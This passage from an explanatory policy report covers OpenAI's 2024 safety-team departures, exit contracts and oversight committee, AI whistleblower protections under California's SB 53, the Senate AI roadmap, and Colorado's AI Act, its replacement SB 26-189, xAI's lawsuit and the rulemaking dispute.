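Piper also wanted OpenAI to promise never to bar critics, or people who refused to sign, from selling their shares. A spokesperson told her that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", which does not answer the question. Control over sales still matters to people who leave. In July 2026 a former OpenAI researcher named Ho, who had just started a company, told Fortune (2026) that he was worried about his vested equity, which was locked up and made up a "huge proportion" of his net worth.

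### Had OpenAI stopped putting safety first?

Critics argued that these events together showed OpenAI now put products ahead of safety. They said the company had promised its long-term safety team compute and not delivered it, that the people who knew most about that work were leaving, and that OpenAI had used contracts to stop them explaining why.

OpenAI said the team's work would continue across the company, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). A safety researcher who works alongside the people building a model may have more influence on it than one in a separate group. But spreading the work out does not resolve the complaint about compute. It also made the pledge harder to check, because there was no longer a single team whose budget anyone could compare with the promised 20%.

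The departures continued after May. Kokotajlo said that nearly half of the staff who had worked on AI's long-term risks had left within several months (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). In September, William Saunders, a former member of the Superalignment team, told a Senate committee that he had resigned because he no longer trusted OpenAI to make responsible decisions about AGI by itself. In his written testimony, Saunders (2024) called for independent oversight and mandatory transparency.

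Altman and Brockman's reply suggests a more favourable interpretation. They believed the best way to make AI safe was to test real systems closely and learn from them. Researchers who preferred to prepare for superintelligence in advance might leave over that without either side being careless. Axios thought the resignations were at least as likely to be a "last gasp of dissent" over the strategy of speed as a sign of a wider split. Such a disagreement explains some of the departures, but it fits Leike's badly, because he also thought OpenAI was doing too little on security and monitoring for its next models.

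Sutskever's view of the company's safety work is less clear. In an October 2025 deposition in Musk's lawsuit, he testified about a 52-page memo he had sent to OpenAI's independent directors before they dismissed Altman. In it he accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. He left this serious criticism out of his friendly farewell. But the memo's main accusation was about Altman's honesty and management, so it does not show that Sutskever shared Leike's view.

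OpenAI stressed that it had never taken anyone's equity, and no known case contradicts this. But a threat can silence people without being carried out, and most of the departing employees Piper learned of had signed the exit contracts. The lack of public criticism before May 2024 is therefore poor evidence that former employees were satisfied.

In June 2025 two nonprofit watchdogs gathered legal documents, press coverage and insiders' accounts into *The OpenAI Files*, which Nolan (2025) described in Fortune. The collection is useful, but much of it repeats earlier reporting, so it should not count as an independent source for the same events.

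There is strong evidence that OpenAI gave long-term safety research far less support than it had led the public to expect, and that its contracts hid disagreement about this. The evidence that the models it released in this period were unsafe is much weaker, and few of the critics' complaints directly addressed that question.

### The Safety and Security Committee

On 28 May OpenAI's board announced a Safety and Security Committee, together with the news that the company had begun training its next frontier model. Many of the board's members sat on the committee, according to VentureBeat. Altman, the chief executive, also sat on it and so was helping to oversee his own decisions.

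OpenAI corrected this in September 2024, when Altman left the committee and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The committee also gained the power to delay a release until it was satisfied about safety.

The committee gained some outside backing in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its commercial business and needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object. As part of the settlement, OpenAI agreed that the committee would stay under the nonprofit and could halt the release of a model. The company can no longer quietly abolish the committee, as it could the Superalignment team, though the power to halt a release would not have given Leike's team more chips.

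### Protection for people who warn

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed it, according to SiliconANGLE's *In public letter, former OpenAI researchers urge increased transparency on AI risks* (2024).

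The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower law did not help them, because it mainly protects people who report illegal acts. In 2024 hardly any law covered the risks that worried them, so an employee who believed a model was dangerous might have no offence to report. The signatories instead asked companies to adopt four principles. Later that summer Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan wrote to Altman about the exit contracts, citing both the open letter and the threat to vested equity.

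California put part of what the signatories wanted into SB 53, the 2025 law that also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks.

| What the letter asked of companies | What SB 53 requires |
|---|---|
| No agreements against criticism over risks, and no retaliation through vested equity | No contract or retaliation that stops covered staff from reporting to the attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company |
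| An anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body | An anonymous internal channel at large developers, with regular reports to officers and directors |
| A culture in which staff can criticise openly | Nothing comparable |
| No retaliation against staff who go public after other routes have failed | No protection for going to the press or the public |

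The law covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken SB 53.

SB 53's protection for employees is narrow. Leike complained about a shortage of chips for research on future systems, which would probably not count as a specific danger. An employee might have a stronger case by arguing that the company had misled the public about how it manages catastrophic risks, which SB 53 forbids. Even then, the law would protect a report to the attorney general, but not public posts like Leike's.

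Connecticut's 2026 AI act includes protection for whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. His bill would protect employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety even if the company has broken no law, a gap in protection that the letter's signatories had identified. It would also prevent employers from using contracts to make staff waive that protection.

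## Legislation: the Senate roadmap and the Colorado AI Act

On 15 May 2024 four US senators published a roadmap for AI policy that left others to write the laws. On 17 May Colorado's governor signed the Colorado AI Act, a detailed statute.

### The Senate roadmap

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, wrote the roadmap with his fellow Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024) reports that they had hosted nine forums on AI in the autumn of 2023. More than 150 experts, including critics of AI, took part, according to Michigan Public (2024), but the forums took place behind closed doors.

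The senators' most concrete proposal was to raise federal spending on AI research outside defence to at least $32 billion a year by 2026. Roll Call's *Schumer proposes $32 billion annual spending under AI road map* (2024) traced the figure to a commission led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Fortune (2024) reported the argument that the spending would repay taxpayers through advances such as cancer treatments. On regulation, the senators asked committees to examine how existing rules applied to AI and suggested a few subjects for new bills, according to IAPP's *U.S. Senate AI working group releases roadmap*.

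Advocacy groups responded to the Senate roadmap with a critical shadow report. Maya Wiley, a civil rights leader, objected that the roadmap's focus on innovation and industry "overshadows the real-world harms", The Hill reported.

Congress has since acted on one of the suggested subjects, the use of a person's image without permission. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish someone's intimate images without their consent, including images made with AI. States, rather than Congress, have set rules for AI in hiring and lending.

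### Which systems Colorado's law covered

Colorado's SB 24-205 was the broadest law any state had passed on how businesses use AI in decisions about people, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). Like the EU AI Act, it regulated the riskiest uses most strictly.

Suppose a Denver company with 200 staff buys a tool that ranks job applicants. It receives 400 applications, and its recruiters interview only the 40 highest-ranked applicants.

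The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defines a consequential decision as one that significantly affects a Colorado resident's access to employment, education, lending, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services, or the cost or terms of any of these. A high-risk AI system makes such a decision or is a "substantial factor" in making it, which means that its output assists in the decision and can change the result. For example, if a system ranks job applicants and only the top 40 get interviews, the ranking is a substantial factor even though recruiters make the final choice.

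Algorithmic discrimination means unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavours people because of a characteristic such as age, race, sex or disability. If 200 women and 200 men apply for a job and a screening tool selects 10 women and 30 men for interviews, it has selected 5% of the women and 15% of the men. That gap may indicate discrimination but doesn't prove it, because the impact must also be unlawful. An employer can sometimes defend a gap by showing that its test measures something the job requires.

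The Colorado law's coverage depended on how a business used a system, not on how capable the system was. A simple scoring program could be high-risk, while a far more capable chatbot usually fell outside the main duties if its terms of use banned discriminatory or harmful content and nobody relied on it for consequential decisions. Unlike California's SB 53, the law did not address severe risks from frontier models.

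### What the vendor and the employer would have owed

In this example, the vendor is the developer and the employer is the deployer. From 1 February 2026, both would have had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination.

The vendor also had to give the employer documents on the tool's purpose, limits, training data and bias testing. It had to summarise on its website the high-risk systems it sold and how it managed their risks. If it learned that the tool had probably caused discrimination, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general and its known customers.

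The employer's duties followed the hiring process:

1. **Before using the tool.** The employer set up a programme for managing the risk of discrimination and completed an impact assessment. The assessment covered the tool's purpose, data and performance, any foreseeable discrimination, and the steps taken against it. The employer had to repeat it every year and after any major change to the tool.
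2. **Before a decision.** It told applicants that it was using AI, for what purpose, and how to reach the company.
3. **After a rejection.** It gave the applicant the main reasons, including how far the ranking had contributed and where the data came from. The applicant could correct wrong data and appeal, with human review if technically feasible.
4. **Every year.** It checked whether the tool was causing discrimination. If it found any, it had 90 days to notify the attorney general.

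An employer with fewer than 50 full-time staff could skip the risk programme, the assessments and the annual check if it met certain conditions, such as not training the tool on its own data. It still owed applicants reasonable care, notices and an appeal.

A company that met these duties gained a rebuttable presumption that it had used reasonable care. If the attorney general sued the Denver employer over the gap between men and women, the court would presume reasonable care as long as the employer had completed all its assessments and notices. The attorney general could still win by rebutting that presumption, for instance with evidence that managers had read a warning about the gap in their own assessment and done nothing.

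Only the attorney general could enforce the law, with a civil penalty of $20,000 per violation, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. Rejected applicants could not sue under it, but they kept their rights under existing discrimination law, and employers could not rely on the presumption in those cases.

### The case for the law, and Polis's doubts

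Senator Robert Rodriguez and Representatives Brianna Titone and Manny Rutinel sponsored the bill, which required companies to look for discrimination in advance. This approach is appealing because employers can detect patterns that applicants can't. If a hiring tool chooses men three times as often as women, a woman it turns down sees only her own rejection, while the employer has the figures to find the disparity.

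Governor Jared Polis signed the bill but sent legislators a letter explaining his reservations. He worried that the compliance rules were complex and that a patchwork of state laws would hold back innovation, and he preferred a federal approach. He also objected that the bill regulated results regardless of intent, whereas discrimination laws generally target intentional conduct. This overstated the difference, since American employment law has long prohibited some practices that have unequal effects without discriminatory intent, and SB 24-205 covered only unlawful impacts. His complaint about complexity was stronger, because a company that merely bought a ranking tool would have needed a risk programme and yearly assessments.

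Technology companies shared his worry about innovation and joined him in calling for changes. Even Phil Weiser, the attorney general who would have to enforce the law, called it "really problematic". In August 2025 legislators failed to agree on a rewrite and postponed the law's start to 30 June 2026.

### xAI's lawsuit

On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Weiser in federal court to stop him enforcing the law, according to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026). The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side two weeks later. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) describes this as the federal government's first attempt to strike down a state AI law under Trump's December 2025 executive order. The National Law Review noted that the order had singled out Colorado's law as an example of excessive regulation.

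xAI and the Justice Department argued that the law violated developers' freedom of speech by making them build the state's views on diversity into their products. They could point to an exception in the text: a company did not commit algorithmic discrimination by using AI solely to widen its pool of applicants in order to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

This argument seems weak for a tool that ranks applicants, because choosing whom to interview is conduct that governments already regulate. It is stronger against the duty to publish a statement about discrimination risks, which does require a company to speak. The statute also excluded any obligation that would adversely affect free speech, but a court would still have had to decide which obligations remained.

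No court has ruled on these questions. On 24 April all three parties asked for a pause because legislators might soon replace the law. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted it on 27 April and temporarily barred Weiser from enforcing the law. He acted on the parties' agreement and made no finding that the law was unconstitutional.

### The replacement

Legislators introduced SB 26-189 on 1 May 2026. It passed the Senate by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Polis signed it on 14 May. Rodriguez, who had sponsored the 2024 law, also sponsored its replacement. The Colorado Technology Association and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce supported the new bill, according to Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026).

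The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers technology that processes personal data and "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The Denver employer's ranking tool would still qualify, but the duties are different.

| | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to prevent discrimination | Reasonable care, for vendor and employer | None beyond existing discrimination law |
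| Vendor's documents | Uses, limits, training data and tests for bias | Uses, limits, training data, instructions for human review, and notice of important updates |
| Employer's checks | Risk programme, impact assessment and annual review | None |
| Notice before a decision | Normally sent directly to the applicant | A prominent public notice is enough |
| After a rejection | Main reasons, correction of data, and an appeal with human review if technically feasible | Within 30 days, a plain account of the decision and the tool's role; on request, correction of data, and human review if commercially reasonable |
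| Discrimination discovered | Report to the attorney general within 90 days | No duty to report |
| Small employers | Exempt from the heaviest duties | No exemption for size |
| Enforcement | Attorney general alone | Attorney general alone, usually after 60 days to fix the problem |

Under the 2024 law, the employer's annual review should have exposed the gap between men and women. The new law gives each of the 360 applicants who miss out on an interview an explanation of their own case, but it doesn't require anyone to compare the groups, which is the biggest loss.

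The new law is firmer in some respects. It defines "meaningful human review" as review by a trained person with the power to overturn the decision. That person must consider the underlying evidence, which for the Denver applicant means reading the application itself, and may not simply default to the tool's output.

It also settles who pays when a rejected applicant sues under existing discrimination law. A court must assign the vendor and the employer each their share of the fault. The vendor is liable only if the employer used the tool in a way the vendor intended, advertised or agreed to. In that case, the vendor cannot use a contract to make the employer cover the vendor's share. The 2024 law had no comparable rule, and many vendors would have had more bargaining power than their customers.

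Enforcement may be limited. Legislators gave Weiser's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need 0.4 of an extra full-time post. Until 2030, companies have 60 days to fix violations, though Weiser can skip this period if a company breaks the law knowingly or repeatedly.

### The fight over the rules

SB 26-189 takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Weiser must adopt detailed rules by then. He published a draft on 11 August 2026 and scheduled a public hearing for 26 October, according to *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, a page from the Colorado Attorney General. A revised draft followed on 6 October.

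Much of the argument is about when a tool "materially influences" a decision. Under the October draft, the attorney general would presume influence if the decision-maker reviewed an output about the person and the decision matched it. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), Crenshaw objected on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that this presumption confuses correlation with causation. A recruiter might reject a low-ranked applicant for reasons unrelated to the ranking.

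That can happen, but the employer could rebut the presumption with evidence that the recruiter had independently reviewed substantial information. Without a presumption, the applicant would have to prove what influenced the recruiter's judgment, which the employer is better placed to record.

Under the August draft, an employer would also have broken the disclosure rule if it could not give the main reasons for an adverse result, according to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*. If the Denver vendor could not supply those reasons, its customer would have had to stop using the tool for such decisions. This could have restrained vendors more than the statute's documentation requirements.

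Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that business groups at the October hearing complained about the short time left to comply. The Chamber wanted at least twelve months after the final rules. Weiser's department offered only a statement that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Crenshaw pointed out that such a statement does not bind the department later.

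The privacy organisation EPIC, which submitted comments with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, called the proposed rules a positive step but warned that deployers could use many of them to avoid responsibility for harm.

Colorado's law is still broader than California's rules on automated decisions, which start on the same day. California covers a tool only if it substantially replaces human judgment (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). If a recruiter properly reviewed the Denver ranking, the tool could fall outside California's definition but not necessarily outside Colorado's.

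### When enforcement could begin

The start date matters less than it seems, because the judge's April order also protects companies from enforcement of the new law. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) bars Weiser from even opening an investigation into violations of SB 24-205 or any replacement passed in the same session. The ban covers violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's planned motion to block the law while the case continues. It is not limited to xAI, so it also protects the Denver employer.

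Commentators disagree about when the motion is due. Bloomberg Government and HR Dive (2026) thought either final rules or a new law would start a 28-day countdown, while Chambers and Partners tied the deadline to the rules alone. If a new law were enough, the deadline would have passed on 11 June, four weeks after Polis signed SB 26-189.

The order supports Chambers and Partners' reading, because it requires xAI to file within 28 days after "final adoption of rulemaking implementing" the 2024 law or any legislation that replaces it. The parties' request for the pause also fits this reading. Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado’s AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* quotes a passage from the request in which Weiser said he did not intend to enforce either law until the rulemaking was over.

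If Weiser adopts the rules on 31 December 2026, xAI will have until 28 January 2027 to file, and the court will then need time to rule. Until two weeks after it rules, the Denver employer could fail to send notices without risking action by the attorney general, then or later. Applicants could still sue for discrimination under existing law.

xAI may also have less to fight about. The National Law Review argued that SB 26-189 makes many of its claims moot by removing the duties on algorithmic discrimination. The order makes no provision for what happens if xAI never files, so Weiser might have to ask the court to lift the ban.

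### The threat of federal override

The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, has claimed that federal law may override state AI laws such as Colorado's. Trump's December 2025 order had told the agency to explain when state requirements to alter an AI model's truthful outputs would force companies to deceive people. According to Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, a July 2026 Trump administration proposal against state AI laws named Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which legislators had already repealed.

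The theory fits the repealed law better than its replacement. Under the 2024 law, the Denver vendor might have adjusted its ranking to narrow the gap between men and women, and a critic could have called the adjusted ranking less truthful. SB 26-189 requires notices, corrections and human review, none of which changes what the tool produces. Discrimination law could still lead the vendor to adjust the ranking, but it predates both AI statutes.

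The commission's opinion alone does not cancel a state statute. A court would have to accept it, or Congress would have to pass a law that overrides the states.
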